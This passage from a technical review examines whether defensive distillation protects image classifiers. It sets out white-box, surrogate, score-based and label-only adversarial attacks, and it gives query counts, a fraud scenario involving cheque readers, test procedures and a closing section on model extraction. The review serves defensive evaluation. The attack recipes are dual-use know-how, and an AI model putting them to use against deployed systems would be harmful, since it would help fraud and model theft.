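If high temperatures protected a network, the average $L_2$ distance between inputs and their adversarial examples should grow with the temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found effectively no correlation (−0.05) between the two. The 2015 attack's success rate fell rapidly over the same range, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, so raising the temperature stopped that attack without making the network harder to fool.

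### What cuts the other way

Distillation increased every average in the table. On MNIST the increases were between 13% and 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the $L_2$ distance rose by 82% and the $L_\infty$ distance by 77%. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added "almost no value" and described the $L_\infty$ results as approximately equal, which fits MNIST much better than CIFAR-10. An attacker who could change an image only slightly would probably succeed less often against the distilled CIFAR-10 network.

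The gain is still tiny in absolute terms. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the largest change to any pixel rose from about 3 levels to about 6, and the paper reports no visible difference between the altered CIFAR-10 images and the originals. The cause of the gain is also unclear. The temperature experiment used only MNIST, so it doesn't rule out an effect on CIFAR-10. The soft labels might have helped a little, or the networks might have differed by chance. Training several networks of each kind would settle this.

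The other unresolved question is why the defence resists the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that Papernot and McDaniel had also tried against it with little success. The attack fails at first because the gradients are zero. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, which should have fixed that, but distillation still resisted the attack. They wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon".

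This may be a sign that distillation does something beyond masking, but it offers little protection, because an attacker who has the weights can use the stronger attack on the logits. The weaker attack was designed for speed. Even on ordinary networks, it reached a randomly chosen wrong class only 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, while the stronger attack never failed.

### Whether the method could ever stop targeted attacks

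Katzir and Elovici argued in 2019 that defensive distillation can't stop targeted attacks even in principle. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, while a non-targeted attack accepts any wrong answer. Their argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = P_i - y_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the class counted as correct in the loss and 0 for the others. A non-targeted attack aims to increase the loss for the true class. As the distillation temperature rises, the true class's probability approaches 1, so its gradient approaches $1-1=0$. A targeted attack aims to reduce the loss for the class the attacker wants. That class has a probability near 0, so its gradient approaches $0-1=-1$, the largest possible magnitude. In the two-class example,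 a fraudster who targets the wrong class gets a gradient of 1,000 (1 times the slope) without dividing by $T$.

Their experiments fit the argument. They took two of the ten MNIST classes at random, distilled a network at $T=30$, and found that it withstood the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it. The targeted forms of both attacks succeeded, though both are much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's. The 2015 attack is also targeted, but one of the two pixels it chooses has to lower the true class's score. Without that gradient, the attack can't find a suitable pair and stops.

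These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of the fast gradient sign attack, because Carlini and Wagner also define a targeted form of that attack. Differences in software may explain part of the disagreement. A program that rounds the target's probability to zero before taking its logarithm can lose the gradient, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps the gradient's value of −1. This difference would not explain why dividing by $T$ failed to help.

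Katzir and Elovici conclude more broadly that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network unable to learn. They reason that training follows the loss gradient towards the labelled class, and a targeted attack follows the same gradient with a different label.

This conclusion is too strong, because a gradient gives the direction to the decision boundary but not the distance. A network could have good gradients and still require changes to the input so large that anyone would notice them. The argument does rule out defences that rely only on hiding gradients, such as defensive distillation.

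The claim that distillation gives "complete protection" against non-targeted attacks assumes that the attacker uses the cross-entropy loss for the true class. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can instead run a targeted attack towards each of the other classes and keep the result closest to the original input. With ten classes, this takes nine attacks instead of one.

### Models that combine compression with the defence

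All the attacks described so far targeted students as large as their teachers. Anyone releasing a compressed model needs to know how well smaller students resist attack, but there is little evidence on this.

*Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* takes its assistant networks from research on compression, but in its experiments the teacher, assistant and student all have the same architecture, so the student is no smaller. The study used Carlini and Wagner's three attacks on all 10,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. These attacks were built to defeat ordinary defensive distillation, so they count as adaptive against it, but the study did not adapt them to the extra distillation step. It also cut the search to 1,000 steps for two of the three attacks, and stopping a search early can make a model look more robust than it is.

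On average, the students needed somewhat larger changes than their teachers, and the distances generally grew with temperature, contrary to what Carlini and Wagner found. The shortened searches can't fully explain this, since the $L_2$ attack kept its full 10,000 steps. Larger logits may also upset the balance between the attack's two terms, so that the same starting value of $c$ gives more weight to misclassification at high temperatures. Repeating the test with the logits divided by $T$ would show whether the gain is real. Even taking its results at face value, the paper concedes that in most cases distillation "cannot provide substantial defense" against modern attacks.

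A genuinely smaller student appears in work on radio links between vehicles. Qi, Liu and Ye (2024), in *Attention-Enhanced Defensive Distillation Network for Channel Estimation in V2X mm-Wave Secure Communication*, trained a large network to estimate how a radio channel distorts its signal, partly on adversarial examples, and distilled it into a lighter one. They attacked the result with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with projected gradient descent (PGD, which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within a limit $\epsilon$), and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They used all three in standard form, with no adaptation to their own defence. Their success rates against the new model look low:

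| Limit on the change ($\epsilon$) | FGSM, one step | PGD, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 5.9% |

The many-step attack hardly improves after $\epsilon = 0.5$, even though $\epsilon = 3$ allows perturbations six times as large. At $\epsilon = 3$ the one-step attack does better, which shouldn't happen, since many small steps can reach anywhere that one large step can. Either the gradients were misleading or the attack's settings were poor, and in both cases the low success rates are not good evidence of robustness. Qi and colleagues' baseline model also seems to be distilled, so their results can't show how much distillation contributed.

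In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested very small models for microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors and household devices. They applied defensive distillation to three image classifiers and then quantised them to 16 or 8 bits. Since exact gradients aren't available for the quantised versions, they used the full-precision models to create the altered images for the white-box attacks, then tested the quantised models on those images.

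Their results against two strong attacks conflicted. Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack reduced the accuracy of all three distilled full-precision models to zero. Its changes were, on average, almost the same size as those it made against undefended models. The $L_2$ distances for distilled and undefended models respectively were 0.26 and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 and 0.81 for a person detector, and 2.57 and 2.42 for a classifier of coffee plant diseases. Yet AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, left the distilled models with accuracies of roughly 65% to 92%, while undefended models fell to between 1% and 10%.

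A tester who ran only AutoAttack would have concluded that the defence worked. Gradient masking would explain the discrepancy, although Costa and Pinto do not draw that conclusion. Distillation raised the estimated distance to the decision boundary only for the CIFAR-10 model, and only from 0.08 to 0.09, whereas training on adversarial examples raised the person detector's distance from 0.22 to as much as 2.88.

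Some tests don't attack the student directly. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) trained a distilled bone-fracture classifier on 100 samples and reported that the defence succeeded 71% of the time. It appears to have made the altered images by attacking the original model, then tested the student on them. An attacker who has the student's weights would have no reason to attack the original model instead.

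None of these studies tested a smaller student against an attack designed for that particular model, so a vendor can't rely on them to claim that defensive distillation made a compressed model robust.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking can also occur in models that nobody tried to defend. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image of a filled bubble, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The software rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient vanished. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

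One of the paper's networks, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, kept 100% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack even when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount. This result could not reflect real robustness, because such an attacker could turn a filled bubble into an empty one. With a loss based on logits, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero. The logit attack gave a usable estimate of the network's real robustness, which lay between these extremes. Accuracy was 99.5% when pixels could change by 16 of 255 levels, 92.1% at 32 and 50% at 64.

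From these cases a tester can draw up a list of warning signs:

- Many gradients are exactly zero, or the logits are far larger than those of an ordinary network with the same architecture.
- The attack doesn't reach a success rate of 100% when it may change the image without limit.
- A larger limit makes the attack less successful. A second ResNet-20 in the ballot study, trained on a harder mix of marks, scored 17% under the cross-entropy attack at a limit of 4 levels but 65% at 16.
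- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- An attack prepared on a different model works better than a direct one. Costa and Pinto attacked an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model directly and left it with 82.3% accuracy, but images prepared by the same method on the full-precision version brought it down to 29.9%.

A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients, so the list can't replace a proper attack.

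### A test procedure

The following procedure suits a distilled image classifier whose weights an attacker can obtain.

1. **Train a comparison model.** It should have the student's architecture and training data but no distillation. If the student is smaller than its teacher, test the teacher too, because otherwise the effect of the smaller size gets mixed up with the effect of distillation.
2. **Inspect the logits and gradients.** Record their typical size for both models, and count the test images whose gradient is exactly zero.
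3. **Bring the logits back to ordinary size.** Divide them by the training temperature. A tester who doesn't know it can use any number that makes the logits about as large as the comparison model's.
4. **Run Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits.** Give it the full number of steps and search afresh for the weight $c$ on each model. Compare the distances as well as the success rates.
5. **Vary the loss, the starting point and the target.** Use cross-entropy and at least one loss based on logits, and restart from several random points near each image. Restarts alone are not enough. In the ballot study zero gradients were so common that an attack could run into another one after its first step.
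6. **Raise the limit on the change until the attack always succeeds.** If it never does, the attack is faulty and the earlier results don't count.
7. **Run AutoAttack, then write an attack for this model.** Find out why each failed attack failed, and change it accordingly.

For the cheque reader, step 5 should concentrate on changes that would earn a fraudster money, such as turning a 1 into a 7. The reverse change usually wouldn't, so an average over all pairs of digits could hide the weakness a fraudster would exploit.

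AutoAttack is useful because it needs little tuning. As Costa and Pinto describe it, two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They keep the step size if the loss has risen in at least 75% of recent steps and halve it otherwise. The third attack looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square, adds random square patches and keeps those that increase the classifier's error, so it needs no gradients.

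One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy and the other a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{largest wrong-class logit} - \text{correct-class logit}}{\text{largest logit} - \text{third-largest logit}}$$

If distillation multiplies all the logits by 100, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the loss stays the same. In theory, then, saturation shouldn't affect this part of AutoAttack. Distilled models' good scores in *David and Goliath* are therefore a reason to check the set-up, especially whether the software passed logits or already saturated probabilities to the attack. The formula also needs at least three classes. For its two-class ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* kept only the top of the fraction, which still worked.

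Standard attacks are the minimum test, because a defence can fail in a way that none of them tries. Carlini and Wagner made this point in 2016, when they urged designers to ask why an attack fails and whether a small change would make it work. Their advice still applies. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defences, names gradient masking and the related problem of obfuscated gradients as the most common reasons for false claims of robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with an automated testing tool, still lists masking as a recurring pitfall and finds no unified procedure that covers every kind of system.

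Research on a different problem, how to stop others from training students on a model's outputs, has reached similar conclusions. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) recommends stating the threat model with any robustness claim, basing the attacker's budget on what real attackers can do, and testing with attacks that use everything the threat model allows. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026) found that adaptive students recovered much more of a protected model's ability than passive tests had suggested. For a classifier with downloadable weights, following this advice means testing against an attacker who has unlimited queries, makes full use of gradients, and knows about the distillation.

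Writing a new attack for every model used to require a specialist, which gave vendors an excuse to skip it. That excuse is getting weaker because AI agents can now do some of this work. In March 2025, the best agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in the original code of research papers. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposed making such automated attack research the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

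## Testing the defence against an attacker who sees only outputs

If the company keeps the cheque reader on its own server, a fraudster can't compute the model's gradients or run the attacks that broke defensive distillation, since those used the weights. But distillation only masks gradients, and hosting the model already hides them. The fraudster can still get gradients from another model or use an attack that doesn't need any.

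If the server returns only labels, distillation may make almost no difference. The label is the class with the largest logit, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. In the two-class example in the previous section, the ordinary and the distilled network therefore give the same label to every image, so an attacker who sees only labels needs the same number of queries to fool either. Real distilled networks also learn from soft labels, so they aren't exact scaled copies of ordinary ones, and measuring any remaining protection requires experiments.

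### Building a surrogate from the target's labels

Four of the five researchers who proposed defensive distillation soon helped to develop an attack that gets round it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who has neither the weights nor the training data and sees only labels. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
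2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate that suits the task. For images, this would usually be a convolutional network.
3. Send the images to the target and record the labels it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one by moving it a short way along the surrogate's gradient.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then prepare adversarial examples on the surrogate and send them to the target.

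The new image in step 5 is

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_c(x)\right)$$

where $c$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, $F_c$ is the surrogate's output for that class, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. The surrogate's output changes fastest in these directions, so labels there help it to learn where the target's boundaries lie. The researchers also tried querying the target with random noise, but surrogates trained on the answers failed to learn.

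The attack works because two models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so an image that fools one often fools the other. The attacker trains the surrogate without distillation, so its gradients are intact.

Step 5 doubles the number of images each time. Starting from $n$ images, the attacker has made $n \cdot 2^r$ queries after $r$ rounds, so 100 images lead to 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can let the set double for the first $s$ rounds and then extend only $k$ randomly chosen images per round. The total becomes

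$$n \cdot 2^s + k(r-s)$$

With $s=3$ and $k=400$, ten rounds take $800 + 2{,}800 = 3{,}600$ queries. Using fewer queries made the surrogate a little less faithful. In one test on a neural network, its agreement with the target fell from 89% to 83%.

### Results on hosted services

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST digits to each service, which trained a classifier without revealing its weights. They then altered the 10,000 MNIST test images with the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon = 0.3$, which changes each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

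MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images when the surrogate's training started from 150 MNIST test images. The rate was still 78.72% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. This second surrogate recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, so the attack can work even with an inaccurate surrogate.

Against Amazon and Google, the team tried both a neural network and a logistic regression (a much simpler model) as the surrogate:

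| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These figures somewhat overstate the danger to a cheque reader. They include all wrong answers, even the 5% to 8% of digits that the services misread without an attack. As $\epsilon$ grew, MetaMind's model labelled most images as 4 or 8, which wouldn't help a fraudster who needs a different digit. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a type that adversarial examples fool easily.

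More importantly, none of the three models used defensive distillation, so these rates don't measure how well it resists the attack.

Digits are also an easy case for the surrogate, because images of the same digit look much alike. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had yet shown that surrogates trained on synthetic images could work for more varied photographs. The surrogate's architecture also affects the transfer rate, although Papernot and colleagues describe the effect as limited. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, transfer rates for nine surrogate architectures ranged from 43% to 76%, and were lowest for those without convolutional layers.

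### The surrogate attack on distilled and adversarially trained models

To test distillation, Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to these models, even with full access to the weights, but succeeded at all three temperatures when they applied it to a surrogate instead. The paper gives the success rates only as curves on a graph, but concludes that the temperature made no difference to whether the attack worked.

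An attacker with less access had thus done better than one with the weights, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

The same paper tested adversarial training, in which the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data. The success rates depended heavily on the size of the changes used in training:

| $\epsilon$ in training | $\epsilon$ in the attack | Direct attack | Attack through a surrogate |
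|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training on small changes seems to have masked gradients as well, because the surrogate attack succeeded far more often than the direct one. Training at 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success to 1.31% at the same $\epsilon$, far lower than distillation achieved at any temperature. The 1.31% is for a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

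### Transferring high-confidence examples

The target model may correctly classify an image that only just fools the surrogate, because the two models' decision boundaries differ slightly. Carlini and Wagner therefore pushed their images well past the surrogate's boundary before transferring them. They used the logit attack from the previous section but raised its setting $\kappa$ from 0, so that the search continued until the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceeded every other logit by $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is 20, the surrogate assigns that class a probability at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times that of any other class.

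Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network on each part. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from the first network to the second rose steadily with $\kappa$, the attack's confidence parameter, and reached nearly 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation at $T=100$, transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

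Distillation evidently raises the $\kappa$ that the attack needs, but larger logits can't be the reason. The attacker measures $\kappa$ on the ordinary network, and the size of the distilled network's logits doesn't affect its labels. More likely, the distilled network's decision boundary lies a little further from the images or has a somewhat different shape. This fits the white-box tests, in which attacks on distilled networks needed somewhat larger changes. A higher $\kappa$ requires a larger change to the image, so distillation makes the attack more visible but doesn't stop it.

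Carlini and Wagner argued that anyone proposing a defence should show that high-confidence adversarial examples made on an unprotected model don't transfer to the protected one. If they do transfer, an attacker can attack the easier, unprotected model and use the same examples against the protected one.

### Adapting the surrogate to the defence

An attacker who has the target's training data could train a surrogate on the original labels without sending any queries. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) compared this with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adds synthetic images to the training data and has the target label both. The surrogate then learns the defended model's mistakes and decision boundaries as well as the task. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the adaptive attack's success rate was higher by 20% or more against seven of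 the nine defences they studied.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much each defence helped by running the same attack on the defended model and an undefended one, then subtracting the undefended model's accuracy from the defended model's. On each of two image datasets, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points.

Defensive distillation was not among the nine defences. One of them, Feature Distillation, is a form of image compression despite its name. The most similar is k-Winner-Take-All, which masks gradients by replacing the network's activation functions. Against the adaptive attack, it did about as well as no defence, and sometimes slightly worse.

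Mahmood and colleagues conclude that developers need both white-box and black-box tests, because a model with masked gradients can pass white-box tests and still fail against a weaker attacker who never uses its gradients.

### Attacks on returned probabilities

Score-based attacks estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly, for example one pixel at a time, and measuring how the returned probabilities change. They should do badly on a distilled model, because its probabilities stay almost exactly 1 and 0 after each small change.

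In principle, the attacker can undo the saturation by taking logarithms, because the softmax formula gives

$$\log q_i - \log q_j = z_i - z_j$$

The difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so exact probabilities would reveal everything the attack on the logits needs. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), a score-based attack, uses log-probabilities in place of logits. In practice, rounding destroys this information. If a two-class service reports probabilities to four decimal places, every logit gap above about 10 appears as 1.0000 and 0.0000, and gaps in a distilled network can run into the hundreds.

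*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a region-based attack that, at each step, adds random noise to the current image, computes the loss from the log-probabilities, and uses the result to adjust the image. A small constant added to each probability avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Against a network distilled at $T=5$, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without noise and over 85% of the time with the most effective amount of noise.

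At $T=100$ the attack did much worse, with a success rate of 26.6% in the paper's table and about 35% in its text. The team then created examples on the $T=5$ network and tried them on the $T=100$ network, which misclassified 78.8% of them as intended. They concede that this isn't strictly a black-box attack, because it requires access to a second model distilled at a low temperature. If a company raises the temperature in an upgrade, the old version may serve as that second model for attackers who saved examples that worked on it.

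These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper doesn't explain how an attacker who sees only probabilities would obtain the gradients that the adjustment step needs, and it reports no query counts. All the rates in its table match multiples of 1/90, so they probably come from about 90 attempts. The results suggest that saturated probabilities hinder an attacker, but a company can't use them to decide where to set a query limit.

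An attacker who finds the probabilities useless can ignore them and use only the labels. Moving the image close to the decision boundary first may also help, because the logit gap is small there, even in a distilled network, and the probabilities start to vary again.

### Attacks that need only labels

A decision-based attack uses nothing except the model's final answer. Brendel and colleagues developed the first one that worked on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack, which reverses the usual procedure. It starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise or, if the attacker wants a particular class, a real image of that class. It then repeats two moves:

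1. Take a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original image.
2. If the model still gives the wrong answer, take a small step towards the original. Keep the step only if the answer stays wrong.

The image gradually comes to resemble the original while staying on the wrong side of the boundary. The attack adjusts its step size to keep about half of its random steps on that side.

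Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on networks distilled by Carlini and Wagner's procedure. They reported squared distances per pixel value, which the table converts to Euclidean distances. The table also gives the distances that Carlini and Wagner found using the weights when they chose the easiest wrong class for each image. The first row shows means and the second medians, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

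| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, with weights | 1.36 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The attacker who saw only labels did about as well as the one who had the weights. Brendel and colleagues call the distances for ordinary and distilled networks "fairly similar", which is fair for MNIST, where the increase was 8%, but less so for CIFAR-10, where it was 52%. The distances are still tiny, but two teams have now found a gain on CIFAR-10, so it is less likely to be due to chance than it seemed from the white-box tests alone.

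The attack's weakness was the number of queries it needed. On ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier, it took an average of 1.2 million queries to finish, though it needed far fewer to fool the model with a change that people would hardly notice. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models run by Clarifai, which identify brands and celebrities. They used only the top label and succeeded on the examples they show, but most of these examples needed larger changes than those for ordinary research models.

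*HopSkipJumpAttack* reduced the cost by estimating a gradient from labels. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes three stages, which the attacker repeats. A binary search between the original image and a misclassified one finds a point near the boundary. The attacker then tests $B$ small random changes $u_b$ around that point, with $B$ starting at 100, and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi_b - \bar\phi\right)u_b$$

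where $\phi_b$ is 1 if the model gives the wrong answer and −1 if it doesn't, and $\bar\phi$ is the average. Changes that lead to a wrong answer count positively and the others negatively, so $v$ points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker steps in that direction and searches again.

Against an MNIST network protected by defensive distillation, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000 when each pixel could change by at most 0.3. When the total change was limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, it succeeded 91% of the time with 2,000 queries. The paper reports that distillation had little effect on the number of queries needed, as expected from the argument about logits and labels. Against an adversarially trained network, with the same 0.3 limit, the attack succeeded only 11.0% of the time with 50,000 queries, though this was still higher than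 the 7.4% for a standard white-box attack.

A fraudster attacking the cheque reader can build a surrogate once and use it to prepare any number of cheques, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack*, a label-only search, needs new queries for every image. At 100 queries a day, the surrogate that needed the fewest queries in the 2016 tests would take eight days to build, and a 1,000-query search would take ten days per image.

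*HopSkipJumpAttack* might work less well if the model could answer "unknown" when its confidence is low, as the "refer to a clerk" answer allows. Distillation undermines this safeguard. Suppose the company refers every digit with a top probability below 99%. In the two-class example, the ordinary network would refer any image within 0.46 of the boundary, but the distilled network would refer only those within 0.0046, because its confidence rises 100 times as fast. To correct this, the company would have to divide the distilled network's logits by the training temperature before applying the threshold.

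### How many queries attackers need now

Recent attacks need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. Many build on RayS, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount $r$ and searches for the pattern of ups and downs that changes the label at the smallest $r$. It reverses the pattern in half of the image, then in quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps each reversal that reduces $r$.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from that of the 2017 paper) proved that this search gradually approaches the sign of the true gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses. Earlier research they cite found that correct signs for only the most important 20% to 30% of pixel values were enough for an attack to succeed more than 70% of the time. Their attack is designed for budgets as low as 100 queries.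 It chooses its first pattern from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries, and then reverses coherent regions instead of equal blocks. They report that it outperformed earlier label-only attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained models and on commercial services.

A fraudster who needs a particular digit has a harder task, because most patterns never reach the chosen class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that a pattern derived from a random image of another class reached the chosen class 21% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A pattern derived from an image of the chosen class reached it 39% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. Their attack makes varied patterns from one or more images of the chosen class, which for the cheque reader could be a few handwritten 7s. It tests each pattern with a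 single query, then refines one that works. It had the highest success rate of six attacks at every budget tested, from 500 to 5,000 queries, including against adversarially trained models.

Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate model, using its gradients to choose where to search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports that this makes its label-only method more efficient. Liu and colleagues warn that the benefit shrinks when the surrogate's architecture is very different from the target's.

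At 100 queries a day, 1.2 million queries would take about 33 years, 1,000 would take ten days, and 100 would take one day. This comparison is rough because the attacks were tested on different models, with different limits on how much the input could be changed. Still, a query limit that looked safe in 2017 may not be safe now.

### A minimum black-box test

A developer can test a distilled classifier without gradients as follows.

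1. Query the model through the interface that customers will use, with the same rounding and the same "unknown" answers. Set the limits on queries and on the change to each image in advance. Include a budget well above one customer's allowance, because attackers can share the work between accounts.
2. Run every attack on both the distilled model and the undistilled comparison model from the white-box procedure. Report the difference in accuracy under attack and the size of the changes.
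3. Prepare high-confidence examples on the comparison model and send them to the distilled one. Raise $\kappa$ until the transfer rate stops rising or the changes exceed the limit. Against Carlini and Wagner's distilled network, a test that stopped at 20 would have underestimated the danger.
4. Train one surrogate from about 100 images and another on the full training set relabelled by the model. Attack both with a many-step method as well as the fast gradient sign method.
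5. Run *HopSkipJumpAttack* with 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 queries per image, and a newer attack designed for small budgets. If the service adds randomness to its answers, rely more on step 4, because label-only searches can fail on noisy answers.
6. If the service returns probabilities, run a score-based attack too, starting close to the decision boundary.
7. Compare the results with the white-box tests at the same limit on the change. If an attack without the weights does better, the white-box tests probably ran into masked gradients, and the developer should repair them.

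If the distilled model does no better than the comparison model, distillation hasn't protected it. If it does better, the developer has evidence of a real gain against these attacks within these budgets. The number of images tested limits the strength of that evidence. Even if attacks on 100 images all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing the test also doesn't show that a version of the same model inside an app is protected.

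A defence that passes a test against one attack can also fail against a later one, even if the model hasn't changed. In the *HopSkipJumpAttack* tests, the 2017 Boundary Attack found no adversarial examples for the distilled MNIST network with 1,000 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, published in 2019, fooled the same network 86% of the time with the same number of queries.

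## Measuring how easily the model can be copied

The surrogates in the previous section were rough copies, good enough for preparing altered images but not for selling. Some attackers want a better copy, such as a rival who wants to offer the same service without paying for the research, or a fraudster who wants a model to practise on unobserved. Copying a model by querying it is called model extraction. It amounts to distillation by an outsider, who uses the target as the teacher and trains a student on its replies.

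Copying a model is harder for an outsider than for its owner, because the outsider has to find their own inputs, usually without the training data, and sees only what the interface returns. But the target model labels every input for them, and labelling is often the most expensive part of building a model. Anyone can copy a downloadable model by downloading it, so the measurements below matter for hosted models, where the developer can still influence how hard the model is to copy.

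### Three things an attacker may want

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted extraction attacks by their goal. An attacker may want accuracy (a copy that gives right answers), fidelity (a copy that gives the target's answers, including its errors) or the target's actual parameters. For a target $T$, a copy $S$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

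$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=T(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the cheque reader and a copy of it each get 9,800 of 10,000 test digits right. They could agree on as few as 96% of the digits, if they have no errors in common, or on all of them, if they make the same errors. The difference wouldn't matter to a rival, but it would matter to the fraudster, because an image that the copy misreads is useful only if the bank's model misreads it too. A developer worried about fraud should therefore also report how many of the target's 200 errors the copy repeats, which the overall agreement rate mostly hides.

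Fidelity has a practical ceiling below 100%. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier using the original's starting weights and order of training images, but the copies agreed with the original model on only about 94% of test images.

Parameters are harder to compare because different weights can produce the same function. For instance, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's outputs. Researchers therefore account for such rearrangements when they compare weights, or report the largest difference between the two models' outputs on any input.

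### What each kind of reply gives away

An outsider who receives probabilities can do almost everything that the owner can do in ordinary distillation. They can't raise the target's softmax temperature, but they can calculate what the probabilities would have been at a higher one:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

For the car photograph, the service would return 0.9932, 0.0067 and 0.0001, rounded to four decimal places. Despite the rounding, applying the formula with $T=20$ gives 0.415, 0.323 and 0.262, very close to the true soft labels of 0.414, 0.322 and 0.264.

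Copying a model by using the differences between its output probabilities fails if the model is defensively distilled, because the probabilities are so close to 1 and 0 that rounding removes those differences. Defensive distillation withholds this information from copiers only as an unintended side effect, and the developer could also withhold it by returning only labels.

With simple models, probabilities can reveal the parameters outright. A two-class logistic regression computes

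$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = w \cdot x + b$$

so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $b$. A model of this type that separates 1s from 7s in images of 784 pixels has 785 unknowns, and 785 suitable queries determine them all. A label says only whether the right-hand side is positive or negative, so the attacker needs many more queries to pin down the same numbers.

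Text can teach a student model more than a label because it may include the working. Twenty lines of algebra give the student twenty examples of what to do next, rather than just the answer "42". Many developers of reasoning models therefore show customers a summary of the working and withhold the full version, called the reasoning trace.

### From 650 queries to part of a production model

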